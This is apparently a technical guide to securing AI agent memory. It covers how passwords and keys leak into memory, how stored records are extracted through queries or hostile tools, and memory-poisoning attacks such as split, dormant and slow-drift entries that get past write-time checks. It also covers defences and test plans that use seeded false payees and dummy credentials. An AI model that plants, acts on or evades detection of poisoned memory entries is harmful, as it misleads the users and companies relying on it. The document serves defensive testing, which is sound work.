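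A reworded version of the original sentence could still get into memory, such as "Payments to this firm have never been a problem." No list of forbidden phrases will catch every version. The payment tool would still ask the employee for approval, because it doesn't read memory to decide whether she has approved a payment. But the note might affect how the assistant presents the request. For instance, it might describe the payment as routine, so the software should write the approval screen from the payment's actual details.

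## Keeping passwords and keys out of memory

A secret is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an API key or a session token. The harm comes from storing it where somebody else could read it. Source labels and protected settings do little to prevent this. When the office assistant's user pastes an API key into the chat, the key comes from a trusted source, is correct and doesn't tell the assistant to do anything.

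### Secrets and personal data

Scanners often look for secrets and personal data together, but the two need different rules. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a home address or a food allergy. An assistant that books meals has a good reason to remember an allergy, and the employee can agree to that. It has no good reason to remember a password, because other software can supply it when a tool needs it. The employee can also replace a leaked password in a few minutes, but she can't change her date of birth if that leaks.

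The sensitivity of a personal fact can depend on what else is in memory. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 synthetic cases in which something private emerges only when an agent combines records from several sessions. For example, one note might mention a weekly appointment and another might give its address, which is that of a cancer clinic. A scanner that reads one note at a time would have little reason to flag either. It has a better chance of catching a working password, because a password is dangerous by itself.

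Agents also save personal facts they don't need. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents with private facts about their users, such as a job title. The agents noted the fact in memory in 93.3% of sessions when a task required it, and in 25.5% when it didn't. Once they had noted it, their later behaviour leaked it more than 80% of the time, whether or not the task had required it. The study calls these facts secrets, but its figures are not leak rates for passwords or keys.

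### How secrets get in without an attacker

Suppose the employee pastes a failing script into the chat, with the API key on one line. The assistant fixes the script and saves a note containing the command that worked, including the key. Even if she hadn't pasted the key, the assistant could have found it in the script's configuration file or in an error log that printed the whole failed request. The summary at the end of the session could include the key from any of these places.

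Command output is the best-documented of these routes. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each in an isolated container with marked fake credentials, both normally and with hostile text in the material it read. Three reviewers then checked the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

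Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed leaks. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked through carelessness. Debug output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless group, or 73.5%. Agent software typically passes a program's printed output to the model, so if a developer adds a line that prints a login token to check it and forgets to remove that line, the token enters the context window every time the skill runs.

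The study shows how easily a secret gets into the context, where any of the write channels can save it to memory. It doesn't measure how often agents save secrets in their own notes, because developers wrote and published these skills. The 3.1% is probably an undercount, because the researchers excluded every skill without a keyword match.

Some secrets end up in files that nobody thinks of as memory. When Claude Code asks to run a new command and the user chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command in a settings file in the project directory. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (Christian, 2026) shows that if a developer types a key at the start of the command, the key is saved too. The developer can keep it out of the saved command by setting it beforehand as an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up.

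Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* measured how often such files become public. The security firm monitored about 46,500 new or updated packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials, including npm logins and GitHub tokens. That is about one in 13 of the published settings files, though fewer than one in a thousand of the packages monitored. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls the credentials "live", which goes further than Lakera's post.

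Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are another source of leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but it plausibly attributes the leaks to popular setup guides that tell people to put the key directly in the file. It also found that about 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, which office assistants often read.

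### Where the copies remain

A secret in memory rarely exists in only one place.

| Copy | Why it can outlast the entry |
|---|---|
| Search index | It may keep the old text until the software updates it |
| Earlier versions | Anthropic's versions belong to the store, so deleting a memory leaves them in place |
| Transcripts and logs | They record the chat and the tool call that wrote the entry |
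| Summaries and derived notes | The agent may have copied the value into them |
| Backups | Restoring one brings the entry back |
| Exported or published files | Other people may have copied them |

Logs can also re-expose a secret. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) planted marked credentials in the workspaces of three agent platforms (OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw). They searched for the credentials in nine places, including replies, memory writes and logs. In one kind of test, the platform's log had recorded a tool call in full, and a harmless request to read the log later exposed the credential again.

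Across the 146 tasks on data crossing a trust boundary, the attack success rate ranged from 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 67.8% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, so both the model and the platform matter a great deal. These rates combine all nine places, so they don't measure how many credentials ended up in memory.

### Getting stored content out through queries

Someone who can only talk to an agent may still be able to read what it has stored. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on a health-records agent and a shopping agent, both running GPT-4o and each with 200 past user queries in memory. The attacker sent each agent 30 prompts, trying to make it repeat the records its memory search retrieved.

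The prompts recovered 50 different queries from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Each search returned at most four records on the first and three on the second, so the attacker's efficiency was:

- Health agent: 50 / (30 × 4) ≈ 0.42
- Shopping agent: 26 / (30 × 3) ≈ 0.29

The health agent matched queries by spelling. When the researchers switched it to matching by meaning, the same number of prompts recovered only 20 to 27 queries, depending on the model used for matching. The search method affected how much leaked, but none of the methods prevented leakage.

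That attack works only if several users share a memory. Giving each user a separate memory stops it, but a tool the agent calls may still receive stored content. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a hostile tool whose replies steered the agent's memory search and got the agent to send back the results. With GPT-5-mini, the tool recovered 80.0% of the records when it had unlimited opportunities and 47.0% when users triggered it only 20 times. The records in these studies were private conversations and requests, but a memory search would return a note containing a key in the same way.

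### Four levels of prevention

The controls below run from strongest to weakest. Each one lets the secret get further than the one before.

| Control | How far the secret gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential service that acts for the agent | It never reaches the model | The agent can still misuse the access |
| Reference in place of the value | The model sees only a name | The agent may be able to look up the value |
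| Scan before the write | It reaches the session but not memory | The scanner can miss it |
| Scan of the store | It stays in memory until the scan | Someone may already have read or copied it |

A credential service keeps a password or key outside the model's context and adds it to a request only after the request has left the agent. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a blog post by hi120ki, describes how Anthropic's hosted agents did this in their April 2026 beta. An administrator stores a token in a vault and links the vault to a session. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a separate proxy fetches the token, sends the request to the outside service and returns only the result, so Claude never receives the token and can't save it to memory.

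hi120ki also found gaps. Anyone with API access to the company's workspace could start a session with a colleague's vault, and so act with that colleague's permissions. The vault couldn't narrow a token's permissions either, so a token that can post messages could do so even if the task only required reading them. Git, the version-control tool, worked differently from MCP tools: the software placed the repository token in the sandbox's local Git settings. hi120ki concludes that code in the sandbox has no way to reach credentials, which seems too strong, since a command that displayed those settings might display the token.

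A credential service works most easily with short-lived tokens of limited scope, but many tools still require a static key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. A vault can also store static keys, but each key remains valid until someone replaces it.

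The next best choice is to store a reference to the key. The assistant's note can say "the booking script uses the key named `BOOKING_KEY`", which is enough to run the script again. How much this protects the key depends on who can use the name to look up its value. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the shell commands that Claude Code runs inherit the secrets in its environment, even inside a sandbox, so a command that lists the environment variables would bring the key back into the context. Claude Code has a setting that removes credentials from the environment, but it identifies them by name or shape and misses any secret whose name and shape it doesn't recognise. It also leaves GitHub tokens in place.

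Scanning an entry before writing it to memory is the last chance to keep a secret out of the store. natnew's *Memory security* recommends checking with fixed rules first, because people can audit them easily, and then with a model. If neither can classify an entry with confidence, the software shouldn't store it. If an agent seems to need to remember a secret, natnew advises redesigning the tool.

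A scan of the existing store can find secrets that the earlier controls missed. LatticeFlow AI's *Memory Store Content Scan (Claude Managed Agent)* sends every memory in a workspace's active stores to a judging model, in batches of up to 20, and fails the whole workspace if the model flags any memory. LatticeFlow AI gives no accuracy figures. The procedure as described covers current memories, so a secret could remain in an earlier version or a transcript even if the scan finds nothing. The scan also sends any stored secrets to the judging model, so it should run somewhere that doesn't keep its input.

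### How scanners recognise a secret

Pattern matching looks for text with a known form. Many services make this easy by starting their keys with fixed characters, such as `AKIA` for Amazon and `ghp_` for GitHub. A pattern usually specifies the length and permitted characters too, and sometimes what may come before or after the key.

Small details in a detection pattern can make a scanner miss a real key. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) varied only the character after a credential and found that Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed the credential when it was followed by any of eight characters, out of 16 that commonly appear there in source code. TruffleHog, another scanner, missed every Amazon key identifier that stood alone but found all of them when the matching secret key was present. The TruffleHog result is less worrying because the identifier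 can't open an account without the secret key.

Entropy tests look for randomness instead of a known form. If *pᵢ* is the share of the text that consists of character *i*, the entropy per character is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the made-up key `k7Qm2xR9vT4bZ8nL`, each of 16 characters appears once, so every *pᵢ* is 1/16 and log₂(1/16) is −4. The sum is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4.0 bits per character. Suppose the scanner flags anything above 3.5 bits:

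| Text | What it is | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `k7Qm2xR9vT4bZ8nL` | API key | 4.0 | Correct flag |
| `lisbon28` | Password for the booking portal | 3.0 | Missed secret |
| `3f9a1c07e5b2d8464d8b06f2a79ec135` | Checksum used to verify a file | 4.0 | False alarm |

The checksum has 32 characters, but it uses each of 16 symbols twice, so it gets the same score as the key. The password scores low mainly because it is short. Text with *n* characters can never score above log₂ *n*, so any eight-character password scores at most 3.0, even a randomly generated one. The calculation also ignores the order of the characters, so `abcdefghijklmnop` scores 4.0 as well.

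The surrounding words can help identify a password. A rule that flags whatever follows "password is" would catch `lisbon28` in "the password is lisbon28", but it would also flag "case-sensitive" in "the portal password is case-sensitive".

Live validation tries the suspected secret on the service it appears to belong to. A successful login proves that the secret works, but a failed one proves little because the scanner may have tried the wrong service. According to GitGuardian, about 46% of critical secrets have no validation method from the vendor. Validation can help staff decide which leaked key to replace first, but a write gate shouldn't accept an entry merely because the login failed.

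Published error rates vary widely with the test material. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Gitleaks found 80% of the secrets in one prepared collection and 90% in another, with no false alarms. *Argus* (2025) used ten popular GitHub repositories, where Gitleaks raised 635 false alarms and TruffleHog raised 370. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on the code of live web applications. Titus was right in 78.4% of its reports but found only 20.6% of the credentials. SecretFinder, which relies on patterns alone, raised 1,402 false alarms. The paper's own tool did best, finding 77.8% of the credentials with 86.3% of its reports correct.

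Adding a language model to pattern matching can remove many false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to judge strings that patterns had already flagged. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.985 out of 1 on 3,000 samples. Half of those samples were real secrets, a far higher share than in an ordinary memory store, so a larger share of the model's flags would be wrong in practice. The test also couldn't include secrets that the patterns had missed.

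All these tests used code or prepared strings, so results may differ for notes written by an agent. A false alarm does less harm in memory than in a code repository, because the software can replace the suspicious string with "[removed]" and save the rest of the note without asking anyone. If the string was only a checksum, the assistant can recalculate it. Designers can therefore set a memory scanner to flag much more than a programmer reviewing alerts would tolerate.

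Even so, closing one route for leaks can leave another open. In tests by Niu and colleagues, the average rate of cross-boundary leaks across five models was about 12 percentage points lower on SeClaw, which checks output for leaks, than on OpenClaw. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was higher on SeClaw (17.1%) than on OpenClaw (8.2%). The researchers observed that models sometimes put the credential itself in the required fields of SeClaw's structured tools.

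### Redaction in Codex and Claude Managed Agents

OpenAI's Codex redacts secrets from the memory fields it generates, but OpenAI still tells users not to store secrets in memories and to review the memory files before sharing them or the Codex home directory. This advice is sensible because the files also contain recent inputs and supporting evidence from earlier threads, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the redaction covers that material or how Codex recognises a secret. An optional feature, Chronicle, builds memories from the user's screen, which could include a key in an open settings page.

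When a secret is in the version history of a memory store, Anthropic lets developers redact the past version that contains it. Redaction removes that version's text but keeps the record of who changed the memory and when. Developers can't redact the current version of a live memory, so they first have to write a new version without the secret, or delete the memory, and then redact the old version.

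Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction, but the design suggests a reason. Agents read the current version, so erasing its text in the history would also change the live memory, without the ordinary write that the history is supposed to record. The required order also makes it easy to stop too early, because the memory looks clean after the first step even though the previous version still contains the key. If the agent saved the key in a note and then edited the note five times without removing it, the developer has to redact six versions. The list of versions doesn't include their text, so the developer has to retrieve each one to see whether it contains the key.

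Redacting a memory version doesn't change the session transcript, which still includes the tool call that wrote the key. Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them.

### The pasted API key

The write gate rejects any note that contains the employee's key. The assistant can still save what it learned about the script and refer to the key by name. It should also tell her that the key is now in the conversation transcript and that she needs to replace it.

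She or the technical staff then take these steps:

1. Create a new key with only the permissions the script needs, and put it in the credential service instead of the chat.
2. Switch the script to the new key and revoke the old one. If there is any sign of misuse, revoke the old key first and accept that the script will stop for a while.
3. Check the online service's usage log for requests that nobody at the company made.
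4. Remove the old key from the transcript and anywhere else it has spread.

Revocation comes before the clean-up because it disables every copy of a key at once. Deletion removes only the copies that someone finds, and an outsider who has already read the key can still use it. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, the owners of 107 repositories removed the keys they had published, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories. Lakera advises developers to treat a key as compromised from the moment it is published, since npm keeps old packages available. Many owners never revoke their keys. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked.

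If the assistant had no write gate and saved the key weeks ago, the fourth step takes longer because staff have to correct the memory entry, redact its earlier versions, update the search index, and check summaries and exported files. They should search for the key with a tool outside the assistant, because typing it into the chat would create another transcript containing it. Their incident report should identify the key by its name or last four characters.

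Backups are harder to edit, but staff can usually let them expire once the key no longer works. If they restore a backup before it expires, they need to scan the memory again before the assistant uses it.

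## Testing the controls and measuring their everyday cost

Weeks can pass between a memory attack and its effect, so testers have to follow an entry across sessions. They should record separately whether a hostile entry got into usable memory, whether the agent later retrieved it, whether harm followed, and how the control affected harmless traffic.

### Following an entry through each stage

Suppose testers send the office assistant 60 emails, each with a false account number for a different supplier, and the assistant later pays three of the false accounts. The overall harm rate is 5%, which is the product of three other rates:

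harm / sent = (stored / sent) × (retrieved / stored) × (harm / retrieved)

If a write gate lets in three of the 60 entries and the assistant retrieves and acts on all three, the result is 3/60 × 3/3 × 3/3 = 5%. Without a gate, the assistant might store all 60 but retrieve and act on only three, which also gives 60/60 × 3/60 × 3/3 = 5%. The assistant without a gate is in a much worse state, because its memory holds 57 more false account numbers that it could retrieve for a later request.

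Real results also differ between stages, so Dash and colleagues measured writing to memory and later use separately in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Agents saved the hostile content in 98% of attacks on average, but the attacks took effect about 60% of the time. The storage rate fell below 100% only for Mem0 and ExpeL, two memory systems that rewrite content before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's text.

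The same study started each attack from a memory that the agent had built up over a five-day working week. Starting from an empty memory would probably exaggerate the danger, because a search would find little besides the attacker's entries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly argues that tests of an earlier attack largely used idealised or controlled settings. That attack's inventors claimed over 95% success at getting entries stored and over 70% at changing later behaviour on most datasets.

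Harm that follows a planted entry may have another cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how harmless memories from earlier tasks can affect an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones. Testers can check by removing the planted entry and repeating the request a few times, because models don't always respond the same way twice. If the harmful action disappears, the entry probably caused it.

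This takes little work in a test because the testers know which entry they planted. Investigators of a real incident don't know which entry is responsible, and *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that checking *K* retrieved memories one at a time means replaying the whole task *K* times. In its airline-booking example, the most suspicious-looking entry is a decoy, and an ordinary-looking one contains the hostile payment address.

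### Where attacks stop in MemPoison

Gao and colleagues built the MemPoison benchmark by expanding 100 basic scenarios into 12,760 drafts. They chose 2,575 for human review and kept 1,227. Each case runs once with the hostile entry and once without it. The hostile text arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent, and the tests cover three ways of storing it.

Without a defence, the ten models gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5 had the highest rate and the older GPT-4o the lowest. Text from tools and other agents did more harm than text from users. Storing whole passages was riskier than splitting them into separate facts, because splitting tended to dilute the hostile content.

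Defences borrowed from prompt-injection research had difficulty with split and dormant attacks, as did the write-time checks described earlier. With Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, attacks succeeded in 13% of single-entry cases, 30% of split cases and 35% of dormant cases.

Giving reliable sources more weight in memory searches worked much better against split attacks than against the other two kinds, probably because a split attack needs several fragments and fails if the search misses one of them.

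Gao and colleagues tested whether entries work together by comparing the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing both:

interaction = effect(*i*) + effect(*j*) − effect(*i* and *j*)

Suppose an agent uses a hostile server only if it retrieves both the server's address and a note recommending that server. Removing either entry prevents the harm, and so does removing both. Adding the effects of the two single removals and subtracting the effect of removing both gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Two entries with independent effects would give 0. The average for split attacks was 0.176, so the combination contributed to the harm, as the researchers expected.

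They also traced where attacks stopped, averaging over models, storage types and write-time defences. The defences blocked 40% of single-entry attacks before storage, but 26% still caused the harmful response, as did 47% of dormant attacks. In 39% of split attacks, the fragments got into memory but the search didn't return all of them. When the search returned every fragment, the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

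Much of the apparent protection against split attacks therefore came from incomplete searches. An agent like HERMES, which doesn't search its memory, would lack that protection, and an agent that does search could lose it if a developer increased the number of results each search returns. Testers who measured only the final harm would wrongly attribute this protection to the defence.

### Effects that single-step checks miss

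According to its author's article in the technology publication Stuff, the Calgary study simulated 2,614 attacks of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In some of them, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying, then less worrying, before the attack took effect. A tester who stopped when the agent seemed to have recovered would have judged it safe.

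The article recommends evaluating behaviour over a whole sequence of interactions. It doesn't give detection rates or name the models, so the study is better support for longer tests than for any particular defence.

Monitoring whole sequences can also produce false alarms. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites research by Leong in which a behavioural detector was accurate in offline evaluation but was almost certain to flag harmless use that followed the same pattern as an attack. Gradual changes in an employee's hotel preferences over several months could look much like a slow-drift attack. Long tests therefore need long harmless sequences as well as hostile ones.

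### What four defences cost when nobody attacks

Some defences do obvious harm in everyday use. Gao and colleagues tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It lowered the attack success rate only from 63% to 59%, while accuracy on clean tasks fell from 94% to 61%. A customised version kept accuracy at 93% and cut the attack success rate to 30%.

Smaller side effects of the defences take more work to find. In *The Price of Safety*, Pritom Bhowmik measured them using LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about what the participants said. The study used the first 150 turns of five conversations, and 255 questions that either could be answered from those turns or tested whether the agent would admit it didn't know. Bhowmik ran each defence three times with the same model and memory software. There were no attacks, so every blocked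 item was a false alarm.

The pattern filter looked for eight kinds of injection phrase, and the source check blocked turns that didn't come from the user. The suspicion check had a model judge each turn before it was stored. The read-time filter had the same model judge each memory when it was retrieved for a question.

| Defence | Items blocked | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) | Extra tokens |
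|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Source check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Suspicion check | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% |
| Read-time filter | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% |
| All four together | 9 turns and 1.3% of memories | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% |

The intervals are 2.4 to 4.6 points wide on each side of the estimate, so a loss of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The gain from the suspicion check probably isn't real either. Blocking one turn changes the memories the software extracts from later turns, so the comparison was between two different stores. Differences between stores can change scores substantially on their own. One conversation improved by nine points under the source check, even though that check blocked nothing.

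The read-time filter withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, though it looks harmless if judged only by accuracy. The filter checked ten retrieved memories per question, so it had ten chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes had been independent, an error rate of 2.2% per memory would have affected 1 − 0.978¹⁰, or about 20%, of questions. The actual figure was lower because some questions lost several memories.

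An audit of 50 dropped memories found nothing in the content of 48 that justified dropping them. Of those 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those 26 drops coincided with a change from a right answer to a wrong one. Bhowmik suggests that the filter wrongly dropped harmless memories because it was given neither the question nor the conversation they came from. Supplying both might help, but it would use more tokens, and the study didn't test it.

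A lost memory could matter more to the office assistant than to an agent that answers questions about old conversations. If the filter withholds a hotel's cancellation deadline, the assistant can still make a valid booking, and the mistake may not cost money until weeks later. Testers should therefore count withheld memories as well as wrong answers.

### The source check that could not fire

The source check showed no drawback on LoCoMo because it had nothing to block. LoCoMo doesn't record where each turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's. The result therefore doesn't show that separating sources has no drawbacks in everyday use.

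For the office assistant, the same rule would block every email, web page and calendar entry, including the hotel's correct checkout time. The gate described earlier accepts or holds such content instead, so its drawbacks would mostly be delays and requests to the employee. Measuring them requires traffic from several sources, including plenty of outside content that is true and useful.

Other published results don't show how much these controls hinder everyday use. GitHub compared its agent with and without memory, which measures the benefit of memory but not the effect of its controls. The source-tracking designs allowed most or all legitimate actions in their tests, but those tests used prepared cases in which the necessary confirmations already existed.

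### A corrected result

In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik reported that the read-time filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. That test used GPT-4o mini for both the filter and the answers, while the comparison without a defence used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Bhowmik later ran GPT-4o mini without the filter and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5-point drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

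The code had other faults that produced plausible numbers instead of errors. When a check still failed after several attempts, the software counted the content as safe. Mem0 also includes the current date in its instructions for extracting memories, so a store's contents could depend on the day it was built. Stores built from the same conversation on different days agreed on at most 47 of 150 turns, while most stores built on the same day agreed on at least 144.

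These faults would affect a company's own tests too. Testers should use the same model, software version and date for runs with and without a control, and should count failed checks separately.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works, sees how it responds and changes the attack accordingly. Many memory attacks adapt only to the agent. According to *Utility Under Attack* (2026), for example, an attack called MINJA gradually shortens its prompts so that the hostile content survives the agent's own storage policy. That doesn't show how well MINJA would work against a defence the attacker had been able to study.

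*Utility Under Attack* uses a deliberately plain attack, with false statements generated in a single pass and no instruction, trigger or optimisation. This is a minimum test that any adequate defence should pass, but a defence that passes could still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. MemPoison's split and dormant cases are harder because they exploit a known weakness of write-time checks, but Gao and colleagues finalised the cases before the final evaluation, so the attacks weren't adapted to each defence.

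Some attacks target particular kinds of memory defence. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites work by Lin and colleagues, who defeated checks on individual entries by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces. It also cites a study by Karamchandani and colleagues of forged reasoning records that got past keyword filters and defences based on agreement between entries.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on SED, a defence that writes new security policies after observing harmful behaviour. The attacker gives SED a real harmful example to learn from, without editing the policies. SED can respond with a policy that still blocks the original attacks but causes a lasting loss of availability. That policy would pass a test that counted only blocked attacks.

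Among the source-tracking designs, Louck's was tested against attacks aimed at the source label. Ouyang and Hou assumed an attacker who knew their system, but tested it with scripted attacks. These tests cover known ways of getting around a label, and a persistent attacker might find others.

Rewording an email does little to get past a gate based on source and type, so an adaptive attacker would do better to look for a route the gate doesn't cover, such as pasted text, an unchecked command line or a person who approves requests without reading them. Adaptive testers need time to look for these routes as well as a program that generates new wording.

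### Preparing a deployment test

The office assistant's employer can run these tests on a separate copy of the system, with invented suppliers and a payment tool that records payments without making them. *MemoryDojo* (2026) similarly limits its benchmark to sandboxed tasks, synthetic histories and locally hosted memory. The employer's copy should start with a few weeks of realistic memory. Testers run every case once with the controls on and once with them off, restoring the same starting memory each time.

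AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends testing user input, tool output, consolidation and messages between agents as routes into memory. It warns that teams often check only the public interface, while the other routes bypass the checks. The highest of its five maturity levels calls for routine exercises that simulate poisoning and its spread, but the guidance doesn't set a number of test cases or a pass mark.

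The test needs harmless entries that resemble the hostile ones, or a gate could pass by rejecting everything. The following seeds would cover the assistant's main cases:

| Seeded entry | Route | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The user prefers aisle seats | Typed message | Store it as her preference |
| A hotel's real checkout time | Web page | Store it as an outside claim |
| A supplier's real new account, also in the company directory | Email | Hold it, then promote it after the directory check |
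| A supplier's false new account | Email with similar wording | Hold it and keep the old account in use |
| A false official travel provider | Web page | Hold it |
| A claim that the user agreed to skip two-factor login | Help page, followed by compaction | Reject it as a permission and keep the login check |
| A harmless procedure for finding cheaper fares | The assistant's own work | Hold it, then make it available after approval |

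Each kind of seed needs enough variations to give a useful result. If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 5% after 60 failed attacks and about 1% after 300. The variations should differ in more than a name or a number, because near-identical copies of one email test little more than the original.

After seeding each test entry, testers inspect the store directly instead of asking the assistant what it remembers. They then start a new session with an ordinary request that should retrieve the entry. Some sessions should come after compaction and consolidation, and some should raise the subject that activates a dormant entry. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry planted through a single email that becomes active only when the user later discusses a sensitive topic,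 so a follow-up session on an unrelated topic would miss it.

### Testing protected settings and dummy secrets

Testers should try to raise the €1,500 spending limit through the memory tool, a similarly named entry, the command line and an email announcing a new limit. After each attempt, they compare the stored setting with the original and try to make a payment over €1,500. They also disconnect the policy service and check that the payment tool refuses to pay, as it should. Finally, the travel manager changes the limit through the console to confirm that authorised changes still work.

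The secret-blocking test uses dummy credentials that give access to nothing. Testers paste some into the chat and put others in configuration files and error logs. The credentials should include keys with known prefixes and short passwords like `lisbon28`, and testers should add harmless checksums to measure false alarms. Testers then search current memory, earlier versions, the search index, summaries and transcripts for the exact values. They should expect a copy in the transcript of the chat where they pasted a value, but should still count it because staff would have to remove it after a real leak.

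In the adaptive round, a tester who didn't build the controls gets a full description of them, sees the result of each attack and has a fixed amount of time, such as three days. The report should give the success rate of the best attack, since a real attacker would use that one. If the designers fix a weakness, they need new cases for the next round, because the old ones can now show only that the fix works on attacks the designers have already seen.

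### Running a recovery drill

Testers write a false payee directly into the test copy's memory, as if the gate had missed it. They let the assistant do a simulated month of ordinary work so that other notes can come to depend on the entry. The technical staff then receive only the complaint a real supplier would make, that a payment hasn't arrived.

The drill measures how long staff take to stop further payments, how many of the affected notes they find and how many valid entries they lose in the repair. AWS recommends keeping an append-only history for reconstructing suspected poisoning and sending alerts to the incident response team. Testers should therefore record whether staff could trace the problem back to the false entry using the history, and whether anyone received an alert before the complaint arrived. After the repair, testers run the mail check and consolidation again to see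 whether the false payee returns.

One drill should use a false entry that is older than how long the system guarantees to keep history. Staff may find that they can identify the false value but can no longer retrieve the one it replaced.

### What to record

| Count | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Hostile entries in usable memory | Hostile entries sent |
| Hostile entries the assistant retrieved | Hostile entries stored |
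| Harmful actions that disappear without the entry | Hostile entries retrieved |
| Harmless entries rejected, and those held | Harmless entries sent |
| Harmless tasks that lost at least one memory | All harmless tasks |
| Harmless tasks completed correctly | The same tasks without the control |
| Requests for the user's approval | Weeks of simulated work |
| Unauthorised changes to protected settings | Attempts |
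| Dummy secrets found, by location | Dummy secrets planted |
| Checks that failed to run | All checks |
| Extra tokens and delay | The run without the control |

The employer should set the limits before seeing the results. Any unauthorised change to a protected setting should stop the deployment, because fixed code is supposed to prevent every such change. A few harmless entries in quarantine are acceptable if staff release them quickly. The limit for harmless entries that are rejected should be lower, because the assistant loses them unless the user supplies them again.

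A result applies only to the versions tested. In Bhowmik's project, rerunning old code on one conversation produced 225 memories instead of 282, even though the memory software received the same settings. Bhowmik attributes the difference to a change in the hosted model. The employer should therefore keep a smaller set of seeds to run whenever the model, memory software or tools change, and at regular intervals in case the provider makes an unannounced change.
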